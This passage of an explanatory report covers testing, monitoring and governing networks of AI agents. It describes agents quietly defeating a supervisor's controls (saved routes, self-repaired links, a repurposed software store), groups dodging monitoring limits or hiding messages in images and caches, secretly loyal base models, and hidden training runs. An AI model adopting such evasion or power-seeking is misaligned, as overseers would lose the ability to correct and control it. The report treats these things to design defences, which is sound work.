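In a second test, ProgramBench, agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. A team of five agents passed 60% of the hidden checks in less than half the time a single agent took. But the team also had five times the token allowance, so this result is a poor measure of how much the agents gained by working together.

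Anthropic tested Opus 5 on images as a single agent only, but the results show how much a model's ability can depend on what it is connected to. On a test of reading specialised charts, Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% when it could crop the image and analyse it with code. Testing a model without the other systems it is likely to work with may also be misleading.

Less than four months after the card, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a much larger team of 1,000 agents, which reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Tests of ten agents may not predict how 1,000 will behave, because tendencies such as following the majority change with group size.

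### Measuring joint gain

Suppose a group scores 70 out of 100 on a set of tasks. Its best member scores 40 alone, and 55 with the group's whole budget. Extra computing therefore accounts for 15 of the 30 points between them, and the joint gain is

70 − 55 = 15

The member that does best with a small budget may not do best with a large one. Testers should therefore run each member alone with the whole budget and use the highest score. They should also let each member use the budget in the most effective way, whether on longer reasoning or on several attempts.

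Chance can easily hide or exaggerate a gain. If the scores are success rates on 100 independent tasks, the joint gain of 15 points has a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 tasks, or somewhat fewer if the group and the single agent attempt the same ones.

To find out which members matter, testers can remove them one by one and give their share of the budget to the rest. Say the group consists of an image model, which is the best member, and two similar sound models:

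| Members | Score |
|---|---|
| All three | 70 |
| Without the image model | 30 |
| Without sound model 1 | 70 |
| Without sound model 2 | 70 |
| Without either sound model | 55 |

If a network has two interchangeable sound models, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the whole joint gain. A tester who removed only one model at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testers therefore need to remove combinations too, and the number of tests grows quickly with the size of the network. Ten members form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groups of one or more. Similarly, cutting off one supplier may not remove a dangerous capability if another supplier offers a similar model.

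Testers can also compare a group of agents that each serve a different person with a single agent that serves everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with simulated users whose everyday tasks required sharing something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. The separate agents got worse results in all four of the study's environments. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests.

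This test is closer to a federated network than most, because the agents acted for different people. But the single agent had an advantage that may be unrealistic, since competing firms would often refuse to give one agent all their requests.

Paliskara and colleagues also tested remedies. For the food orders, they blocked agents from ordering until the agents had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did. The comparison matters because some failed orders will succeed on a second attempt without any change.

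### Testing the whole system in stages

A single score cannot show how a group behaves over weeks of use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages, so that early failures do little damage. They wrote the report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The stages are:

1. Simple simulated scenarios that require agents to coordinate or make trade-offs.
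2. A realistic but fully isolated copy of the working environment.
3. A small pilot in the real world, with extra human supervision.
4. Full use, with continued monitoring.

If the results of one stage conflict with those of the previous stage, testers should find out why before continuing. A pilot can still mislead them, because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear when people supervise the system less closely.

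A simulation runs the real agents in an artificial environment. This environment should include everything that will connect or restrain the agents in use, such as message systems, shared databases and access controls. Agents respond to what has already happened, so a group may behave well at first and badly after several rounds. Testers can cut a communication channel, insert a faulty agent, or add agents until the group's behaviour changes. They can also reword the agents' instructions without changing the meaning. If the group then behaves very differently, its earlier good results were fragile.

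Simulations leave things out, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 0.5% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 10, the estimate for real use is 5%. Choosing the factor requires judging how realistic the simulation is.

The method doesn't work for the failures that matter most, because they are rare enough that testing may find none, and multiplying an observed rate of zero by ten still gives zero. If none of 300 runs fails, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. Multiplying this 1% by the factor of ten would be safer, and gives 10%. Reid and colleagues recommend using deliberate attacks and disruptions to look for rare failures, because repeating normal runs is inefficient.

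Most records of agents' work are text, and a language model acting as a judge can read them much faster than people can. Reid and colleagues advise checking the judge against human decisions, and again whenever the tasks, the connections or the underlying models change. An organisation that controls all its agents can do this, and their report covers only that case. In a federated network, a partner might replace its model without telling anyone, and the judge could become unreliable without any visible sign.

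*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) automates some of this testing. The software attacks individual agents, the channels between them and the system as a whole, and a language model judges the results. The 300 systems it tested, which another program had generated, passed 6.8% of the tests of individual agents, 13.2% of those of channels and 1.3% of those of the whole system.

These figures suggest that systems built without special protection are easy to attack, but carefully designed products may do better. Wang and colleagues also say that the judge's accuracy needs further study. The software can use the same judging instructions to monitor a system in operation, which saves work, but any kind of problem the judge misses in testing will also be missed in use. The tests measure how well a system resists attacks and failures, so a system could pass all of them and still have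 a dangerous joint capability.

### Signs that a capable group is forming

Tests before release cannot cover groups of agents that form later, and monitoring agents one by one can miss work that a group has divided into harmless-looking parts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the whole network for changes in what groups can do and how they are organised.

One proposal is to track the hardest tasks solved by the most capable groups of agents, and how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. If a market recorded every job, its records might show, for example, that groups had begun to complete engineering projects no member had finished alone. However, the records would cover only tasks already attempted. A network might be able to design a poison long before anyone asked it to, and only a deliberate test would reveal this.

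Tomašev and colleagues would also watch for sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially if agents are gathering resources and coordinating more closely at the same time. In the earlier example of a ten-step job, a better orchestrator raised the success rate from 0.9% to about 42%. An operator running 100 such jobs a week would easily notice successes rising from about one to about 42.

Gradual growth is harder to spot than a sudden jump. If the success rate rose by a tenth of its value each week, it would go from 0.9% to 42% in about 40 weeks, and no single week would look alarming. Tomašev and colleagues accept that general intelligence might emerge this way, and suggest tracking long-term trends as well as looking for jumps.

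The third sign is a tight cluster in the interaction graph, the map of which agents exchange messages, tasks or resources. Tomašev and colleagues call a stable cluster with heavy traffic a possible "intelligence core". Suppose 100 agents send each other 1,000 messages in an hour, and 400 of those messages are between the same five agents. Those five form 10 of the network's 4,950 pairs and average 40 messages per pair, while the other pairs average about 0.12.

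A cluster this tight deserves attention, but five agents running a payroll might look the same on the graph. Once the graph has identified a cluster, someone has to test what the cluster can do. The graph must also include indirect links, such as the shared store that OpenAI's agents used.

Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic controls that would isolate the agents involved and limit their resources when monitoring raises an alarm. These controls could also respond to a group that uses an unusual share of the computing power, or an agent that creates new agents unusually fast. Investigators would need standard logs of each agent's instructions, tool use and surroundings to work out afterwards how the group had formed.

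Tomašev and colleagues have not tested these proposals on a working network. They note that existing methods for finding clusters come from the study of human social networks and would need changes to account for agents' skills.

### What a federated network hides

All these methods work best for an operator that can observe every exchange. In a federated network, each firm normally sees only the messages that its own agents send or receive. If ten firms run ten agents each, one firm can observe 945 of the 4,950 possible pairs of agents, or 19%. It could not see a tight cluster among the other firms' agents.

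| Firms that share their records | Pairs they can observe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 9 | 99% |

Half the firms could therefore observe three-quarters of the pairs, so monitoring would not require every firm to take part. The firms could also look for clusters by sharing only the counts and times of messages, which would reveal less about their business than the messages themselves. But a group trying to avoid detection could work through the firms that had not joined.

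Even a complete map would be hard to interpret if agents kept changing. Unlike people in a social network, agents can disappear, restart or multiply whenever their owners choose. If a cluster replaced its members every hour, monitoring software might record many brief groups instead of one lasting group. Tomašev and colleagues want a register of owners for a closed market. This would help because it would also cover agents that other agents create, but the open internet has no such register.

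A group can also avoid a fixed limit by staying just below it or by dividing its traffic between channels. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limits that are secret and change over time, but firms in a federation would find these hard to agree on. Every firm would want to know which rules might stop its agents, and any firm that knew the rules could leak them.

In multimodal networks, agents could also send content that text monitors cannot read, such as a photograph, a recording or a KV cache. Converting photographs and recordings into text helps only if the description includes the harmful part. In the *Agent Smith* simulations, the harmful content was a specially altered image, and an ordinary caption would probably not reveal the alteration. A monitor that processes images directly might detect the alteration, but might also be vulnerable to it, as the agents were.

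Nobody has a reliable way to read a cache from another firm's model. Reid and colleagues note that methods for analysing a model's internal workings are underdeveloped and require access to its weights. Even when an agent's reasoning is readable, it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

The cluster search is probably the most useful of DeepMind's proposals for multimodal networks, because it uses message counts, sizes and times, which are available whatever format the messages take. It could reveal that two agents had begun exchanging large files every few seconds, but finding out why would require the cooperation of the agents' owners.

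### Withdrawing a capability

Monitoring will miss some things, so an overseer also needs to be able to withdraw a capability after discovering it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) calls a system reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw a collective capability, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation safely.

In one example, a group of agents manages deliveries. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send the vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. The checkers then learn to save verified routes, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, a checker passes a saved one through a repaired link, and the vehicles keep going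 into the closed region.

No agent has broken a rule, and deliveries have become faster. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer stops anything. Ordinary measures of performance and compliance would not reveal this change, which would become apparent only if someone tried to close a region.

Han and Boyle propose adding a new control before the old one stops working. In the example, the software that sends out vehicles could require a current authorisation for the region. The checkers can then keep their saved routes, because vehicles can't be sent on them without that authorisation.

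They define the condition formally. For each possible intervention J, Risk(J) is the highest probability that the forbidden effect still occurs, allowing for how the agents might adapt, and Service(J) is how much useful work continues. The acceptable interventions are

F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

where ε is the most risk the supervisor will accept and u is the least service. The system stays reversible as long as F contains at least one intervention. Suppose ε is 1% and u is 80%, and the figures for the delivery agents are as follows:

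| Intervention | Risk before learning | Risk after learning | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 30% | 90% |
| Require authorisation | 0.5% | 0.5% | 85% |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the agents learn, the first two interventions are both acceptable, but afterwards only the authorisation rule is. Without it, the supervisor would have to choose between letting vehicles into the closed region and stopping all deliveries. A shutdown always removes the risk, but people may hesitate to use it if it is the only option left.

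If a supervisor cuts a link to stop deliveries, a repair agent may treat the cut as a fault and build a replacement. Similarly, after OpenAI rebuilt its store, agents soon found another way to use it as a message board. Han and Boyle suggest letting agents propose repairs but requiring approval from a separate process that the agents cannot change.

They also want developers to keep a record for each control, listing what the control blocks, which assumptions it depends on and which events should prompt a new check. For the authorisation rule, one such event would be a dispatcher passing its authority to another agent. If nobody logs this, the rule may still work, but the supervisor can no longer justify relying on it.

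Han and Boyle think stopping should require less evidence than restarting. Someone with advance approval could impose a limited restriction immediately, but lifting it would require new evidence and independent consent. This is sensible where a delay could be dangerous, although making a service easy to stop could also let a rival or a careless official disrupt it.

The proposal is a research plan and has no experimental results yet. Han and Boyle suggest starting with one group of agents and making several versions that differ in what the agents remember and how they delegate. Researchers would then impose the same restriction on each version and measure how often the forbidden effect still occurs. This would measure the risk only for the adaptations the researchers tried, but the definition requires the worst case.

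They think control is hardest when agents span several organisations, because no administrator controls every copy or every way of acting. It should be easier when the harm has to go through a few institutions, whoever owns the agents. For example, a laboratory can refuse to synthesise a compound, and a bank can refuse a payment, without knowing which models planned it. Malicious code has no comparable bottleneck because any agent with a computer can run it.

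## Where capability concentrates in a network

Networks of models also have internal bottlenecks. A network with a hundred members may depend on one orchestrator, a base model that most of its agents share, the directory agents use to find each other, or a few owners of computing power. Anyone who controls one of these can direct or withhold the network's capabilities, even if they own few of its members. Both overseers who want to stop a network and people who want to take it over will therefore look for these bottlenecks.

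### Measuring shares

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If ten companies each own a tenth of the models in a network, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. If two orchestrators route 60% and 40% of the tasks, the index is 60² + 40² = 5,200. With a single controller, it is 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is ten for the model owners and about 1.9 for the orchestrators.

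The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, while the 2010 version set the threshold at 2,500, according to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency ledgers. In a network where ten equal firms own the models and two orchestrators decide which of them get work, the orchestrators score far above both thresholds and the model owners score below both. A regulator who counted only the model owners would miss the concentration among the orchestrators.

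*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes calculating the index from each agent's share of tasks. It warns that in a very concentrated market, choosing between agents becomes trivial and the remaining providers may gradually lose their business.

### The orchestrator

A share of the work does not reveal whether others could do without the firm that does it. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures this more directly. Imagine that the members of a group join one at a time, in every possible order, and that each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. A member's Shapley value is its average credit:

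φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of members, S is a set of members that could have joined before member i, and v is what a set of members can achieve. The sum covers every possible S.

Suppose a task needs the orchestrator, O, and either of two sound models, A and B. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Member whose arrival makes success possible |
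|---|---|
| O, A, B | A |
| O, B, A | B |
| A, O, B | O |
| A, B, O | O |
| B, O, A | O |
| B, A, O | O |

The orchestrator gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3, and each sound model's value is 1/6. But removing one sound model at a time would show no contribution from either.

Adding specialists makes the orchestrator more powerful, so a network can become more concentrated as it gains members. With nine interchangeable sound models, the orchestrator's value rises to 9/10 and each sound model's falls to 1/90. Adding a second, equally good orchestrator has the opposite effect. With two orchestrators and two sound models, each of the four has a value of 1/4.

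*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Shapley values to divide credit among agents in groups that ran entirely on GPT-5.4, and scored how evenly the credit was spread, with 1 meaning equal shares. Groups with an orchestrator that planned tasks in Minecraft scored 0.58 when the researchers calculated credit by removing agents, because much of it went to the orchestrator. The score was 0.93 when they instead kept every role but changed the model behind it.

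The groups needed an orchestrator, but which model filled that role mattered much less. If this holds for federated networks, the company that runs the orchestrator has more power than the company that supplies its model. The result is partly due to the groups' design, since a group designed around an orchestrator often cannot work without one. A real network might be able to replace a lost orchestrator, as in July 2026, when other agents took over much of the first coordinator's work.

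Shapley values are also hard to measure across several firms, because no firm can switch off its rivals' agents. Lu and colleagues tested a shortcut in which a language model estimates how the group would do without a given agent. On the Minecraft tasks, the estimates were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the group failed.

The agents that contribute most to a network's capability may not be the ones that most affect how well it behaves. Lu and colleagues replaced the models behind three agents in a group that gave medical advice. The group's score on medical ethics rose by 4 percentage points, and its diagnoses stayed just as accurate. An inspector who examined only the agents that contributed most to diagnosis could have missed the ones that lowered the ethics score.

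### Directories and hosting

Anyone can use an open protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but agents still need a directory to find tools and a working connection to reach them. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 servers that offer tools to agents and are listed in two public directories. Only 76 responded, and 65 of those were on the network of Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and relays traffic to them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration with a maximum of 10,000, was 7,360 for these networks. A failure at Cloudflare could therefore cut agents off from most of the responding servers at once.

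The score depends heavily on the sample. Sohail took 150 of the 179 addresses from Smithery, a commercial directory, and all 56 of those that responded ran on Smithery's own domain. If all 56 go through Cloudflare, as the totals suggest, the 20 servers from the other directory have an HHI of about 2,750. That is still highly concentrated, but 20 servers are too few for a firm conclusion. Neither directory covers companies' private tools.

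Smithery also handles logins for the servers it hosts. Of the 56 that responded, 53 required a login before listing their tools. The login requirement protects the servers but prevents outsiders from checking the tool descriptions for hidden malicious instructions. Across both directories, 83% of the servers that responded could not be checked this way. A directory that hosts tools can thus control who uses them and who inspects them.

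### A shared base model

Ten firms may each run a tenth of a network's agents but rent the same model from one company. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is then 1,000 for agent operators and 10,000 for model suppliers. The supplier can change or withdraw the model for everyone, and any flaw in it affects every agent.

One way to measure the resulting lack of variety is to ask how many independent agents a group is worth. If N agents make errors with correlation ρ, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, the effective number is

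N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to simulated markets in which agents bet on which of two answers was right. Copies of one small Llama model had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Markets with 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent.

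Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Mixing models helped, but at that correlation even an unlimited number of agents would be worth only 2.5.

Much of the similarity came from preference training, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. With one 70-billion-weight model, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Training that makes each agent more helpful may therefore make a group of them less varied. But the experiments mostly used small text models and questions about common misconceptions, which different models may have learned from the same sources.

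*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

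They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had judged independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

In one of their comparisons, a Meta model that handles images and a related text-only model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The questions were all text, so the two might make quite different mistakes about a photograph. But a firm that added the image model to check the text model's written answers would gain almost nothing.

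Models from rival developers can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if three good forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by the same amount. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

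*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that any claim of excessive similarity depends on what counts as independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are easy. Each model is right half the time overall, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 50% of questions. The actual figure is 82%, even though neither model's success on a question of given difficulty depends on the other's.

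Shared failures, whatever their cause, are dangerous for an overseer who relies on models to catch each other's mistakes. The remedy does depend on the cause. Mixing models helps if the failures come from shared training, but does little if the questions are hard for every model.

### Computing power

Every agent runs on chips, and a few companies own most of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data do not cover every owner.

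If five companies together hold 71% of a market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is at least 5 × 14.2², or about 1,000, and higher if their shares are unequal. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports an HHI of only about 540 for computing and hardware because it counts links between suppliers and customers instead of market shares. A company that supplies a huge number of chips through a few links can therefore appear unimportant.

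The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
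| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, roughly 40% of the world total of 15.7 million given in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Most AI chips were therefore used for something else, but Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

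OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. A network that combines their models may therefore depend on the same few providers, some of which also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The owner of a data centre could stop every agent that runs there but may not know what those agents are doing.

### Power in human hands

People who seize a country by force have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. They describe three routes:

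1. A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader alone.
2. Someone at a developer secretly trains models to serve a person or small group. If these models help to build their successors, they may pass on the loyalty.
3. A small group keeps the most capable systems to itself and uses them to plan, hack or develop weapons while everyone else has weaker ones.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. They are mainly concerned with a leading developer or a government, so their argument needs some changes to apply to a federated network.

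Exclusive access should be harder to obtain if a network's ability depends on many owners, since some of them could withdraw. Goertzel's secret sharing would make their cooperation a technical requirement for the most important steps. But to know when to withdraw, each owner would have to recognise the plan from the part they receive.

Secret loyalties could spread further in a network than in a single company. If a hundred firms build agents on one base model with a hidden loyalty, all hundred firms' agents would share it. Ownership of the agents would appear widely spread, and AI critics built on the same model could not be trusted to expose the other agents. This is a strong reason to audit widely used base models first, even if each is too weak to be dangerous by itself.

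### Power in a group of agents

Power could also collect in a group of agents without any person intending it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a patchwork AGI could quickly outcompete the rest of a market and then use its resources to resist correction. They want rules that prevent any agent, orchestrator, owner or group of agents from gathering outsized power and computing resources. They suggest taxes on excessive accumulation and extra inspections for anyone who seeks too much power.

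The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage shares, measures concentration but does not define how much is too much. A market operator could set a limit, but owners could evade it if the index counted each agent separately. If one agent does 60% of the work and four others do 10% each, the index is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. If the first agent's owner replaces it with six agents that do 10% each, the index falls to 1,000, although the owner still controls 60% of the work.

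A register of owners would let the operator add up the shares of all agents with the same owner. It would not reveal that agents with different owners had begun to act together. To find such groups, the operator needs the interaction graph and tests of what each group can do. The operator should therefore have records of both ownership and interaction, because owners hold power in the network and groups of agents might too.

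An agent that always obeys its owner is unlikely to join a group of agents that defies people, but it would help its owner seize power. An agent that refuses some orders offers better protection against an owner who seeks power, but people then have to rely on its judgement about which orders to refuse. A partial solution is to train agents that may refuse a task but never resist shutdown, though this does not settle who should have the authority to shut them down.

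Someone has to enforce limits on power, and powerful people or the network itself could capture the enforcement system. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the authorities could revoke an agent's identity, freeze its deposits and pause trading. Someone who captured these powers could expel rivals and exempt their own agents. Secret alarm thresholds would also make it harder for outsiders to notice an operator applying the rules unfairly.

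One proposal calls for several independent overseers but leaves the problem of capture largely open. Rules could let any overseer briefly pause part of the market but require a majority for permanent actions such as expelling an agent. With three overseers, an attacker who captured one could then cause delays but not expel anyone. This works less well if all three rely on monitors built on the same base model.

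### Training over the internet

If a few companies hold too much computing power, an obvious remedy is decentralised training, in which a community trains a model over the internet on many smaller computers that belong to different people. Nobody controls the whole process. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from distributed training, in which one large company connects several of its own data centres and so gives up no power.

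Slow home internet connections are the main technical obstacle to distributed training. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years if ordinary connections had to carry every update in full. Developers avoid this by compressing what the sites send and by using methods related to federated averaging, in which each site trains for up to 500 steps between exchanges. These methods waste some computing power. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting computing power by a third, and 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing power as one data centre would.

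By December 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times fewer than the largest models of the time. The largest active network, Templar, had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre. The training of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model, on that network has since shown that slow connections are less of an obstacle than they seemed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the sites compressed their updates by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality and spent 94.5% of the time computing.

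The computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading laboratories. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI expects decentralised training to keep growing quickly but not to catch up this decade, because volunteers and small firms would need an enormous number of chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could manage a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's hardware could manage a run about 100 times larger.

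It may still spread capability in a more modest way, since these projects often publish their weights, and more people could then run a fairly strong model without depending on a large developer. But a published model can't be recalled, and if most agents used the same one, the network would still have a single base model.

The effect on oversight could come sooner. Many proposals for regulating AI assume that training an advanced model requires a large data centre, which inspectors can find from satellite images or electricity use. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a developer who hides a training run by dividing it among small sites with ordinary internet connections. In these three cases, each site has no more than 16 advanced chips and the run takes up to two years. The last column gives the size of a well-designed run in a single data centre that would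 produce an equally good model:

| Threshold (operations) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent central run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, in a proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶, in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A hidden training run at the lowest threshold looks cheap and easy. A run at the highest threshold would cost billions of dollars and produce a model no better than one from a centralized run a fifth of the size. It would also need staff at thousands of sites, any of whom might reveal the project. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published results to much larger scales, although Rahman usually chose pessimistic assumptions about how well the methods would work.

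A developer could also rent computing power from several cloud companies and keep each rental below the level that the company must report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid money-laundering checks, and suggests that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. The laws' thresholds would still apply to a model trained this way, since they count the total computing used, but regulators would find it harder to learn that the model existed.

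Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowers and requiring small clusters to register if they have a lot of memory. The memory rule should help because each site, or small group of sites, has to hold a copy of the model. Spreading a training run over many sites can conceal a concentration of power as easily as it can break one up, and the developer in the simulation still controls every site. It is therefore appropriate that these measures are designed to find a hidden owner.

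## Who is responsible for a network, and which rules reach it

The hidden training run in Rahman's simulation uses many sites but has one owner, so investigators who find that owner know whom to hold responsible. A network of agents from many firms may have no single owner. If the network causes harm, several firms may each have supplied a part that worked as intended, and most of the rules that apply to them cover individual models or products.

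### One purchase in three settings

Reid and colleagues examine how attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation fail as agents move from one firm's control to environments with shared rules, and then to open environments with no central authority. Attribution means identifying which agent caused an outcome and who was behind it. Authorisation means keeping each agent within the permission someone gave it. Oversight means that people can follow what agents do and step in, and evaluation means checking that the system is fit for its purpose.

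| Practice | One firm | Several firms with shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The record is scattered across agents | Each firm's records stop at its own boundary | Many agents have no identity that others can check |
| Authorisation | An agent with permission acts for one without it | A firm cannot undo a deal alone | Nobody can stop every copy of an agent |
| Oversight | Agents act faster than people can review | No firm can observe the overall pattern | Messages may drift into formats people cannot read |
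| Evaluation | The firm tests agents separately | No firm can assemble the whole system for a test | Strangers can hide what their agents can do |

Suppose the repair firm with the faulty pump lets its agents buy a new bearing. At first, every agent belongs to the firm. The diagnostic agent asks the purchasing agent for "a bearing for the pump, urgently" but doesn't give the size, so the purchasing agent orders the usual size, which is wrong. Reid and colleagues give a similar example in which a travel assistant books a business-class flight from the wrong city. They propose a form with required fields, so that an empty field makes the second agent stop and request the missing detail.

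The diagnostic agent has no permission to spend money, but the purchasing agent may treat any request from another agent as approved. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The firm can fix it by checking permission at every purchase. It can also give each agent its own identity in the logs and test the two agents together. Human review is harder to fix, since people who approve hundreds of orders a day may stop reading them. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known bad orders to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

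Next, the firm buys through an online marketplace whose rules bind every buyer and seller. In an example from the same report, a buyer mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer made the mistake but can no longer correct it alone, because the seller may already have shipped the goods. The marketplace could help by making both agents confirm the terms and allowing a cooling-off period.

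The firms may also disagree about what happened. If one agent interprets "delivery by Friday" as dispatch and the other as arrival, each firm's records will show that its own agent kept the agreement. The marketplace therefore needs shared definitions and logs that each firm signs and cannot secretly change.

Finally, the purchasing agent searches the open internet and finds an unknown seller with thousands of good reviews. One party may have written all of them under different identities, a tactic called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 each. If the bearing never arrives, the firm may not know whom to sue.

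The firm can respond by limiting the agent to a narrow task or by joining voluntary schemes, such as identity registries and reputation services, each run by a different body. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement of separate schemes polycentric governance. The schemes cover only those who choose to join, which dishonest sellers have little reason to do.

A firm can also end up in the open setting without choosing to. For example, a customer-service system built for people becomes part of a wider network as soon as a customer uses an AI agent to contact it.

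Much of this is still a forecast. Walmart, for example, already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but humans negotiate for the suppliers. There is more real-world evidence for the single-firm failures than for the open-environment ones, many of which come from simulations or theory.

### DeepMind's four layers

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for a market in which agents trade with one another. The first is the design of the market, and the second is minimum safety standards for every agent that enters. The third is monitoring and human oversight, and the fourth is law, insurance and other outside institutions.

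The layers are meant to make up for each other's failures, but as with Drexler's critics, this works only if they fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that many of the measures do not yet exist in practice.

| Measure | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gated environments | Companies isolate their own agents | A gated market that many firms share |
| Agent identity | Payment schemes that recognise agents, and technical standards | A directory that ties every agent to a legal owner |
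| Circuit breakers | Pauses on stock exchanges and limits within one platform | A halt across several platforms |
| Liability | Product and company law | Rules written for groups of agents |
| Insurance | Some cover for one company's AI tools | Insurance as a condition of entering an agent market |

A gated environment separates agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and people check code, payments and messages before these take effect outside. A completely sealed market would be the safest, but its agents could not buy anything from outside, such as a bearing. Every channel that makes the market useful is also a way out, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. OpenAI's shared software store was such a channel, because agents needed it to install programs.

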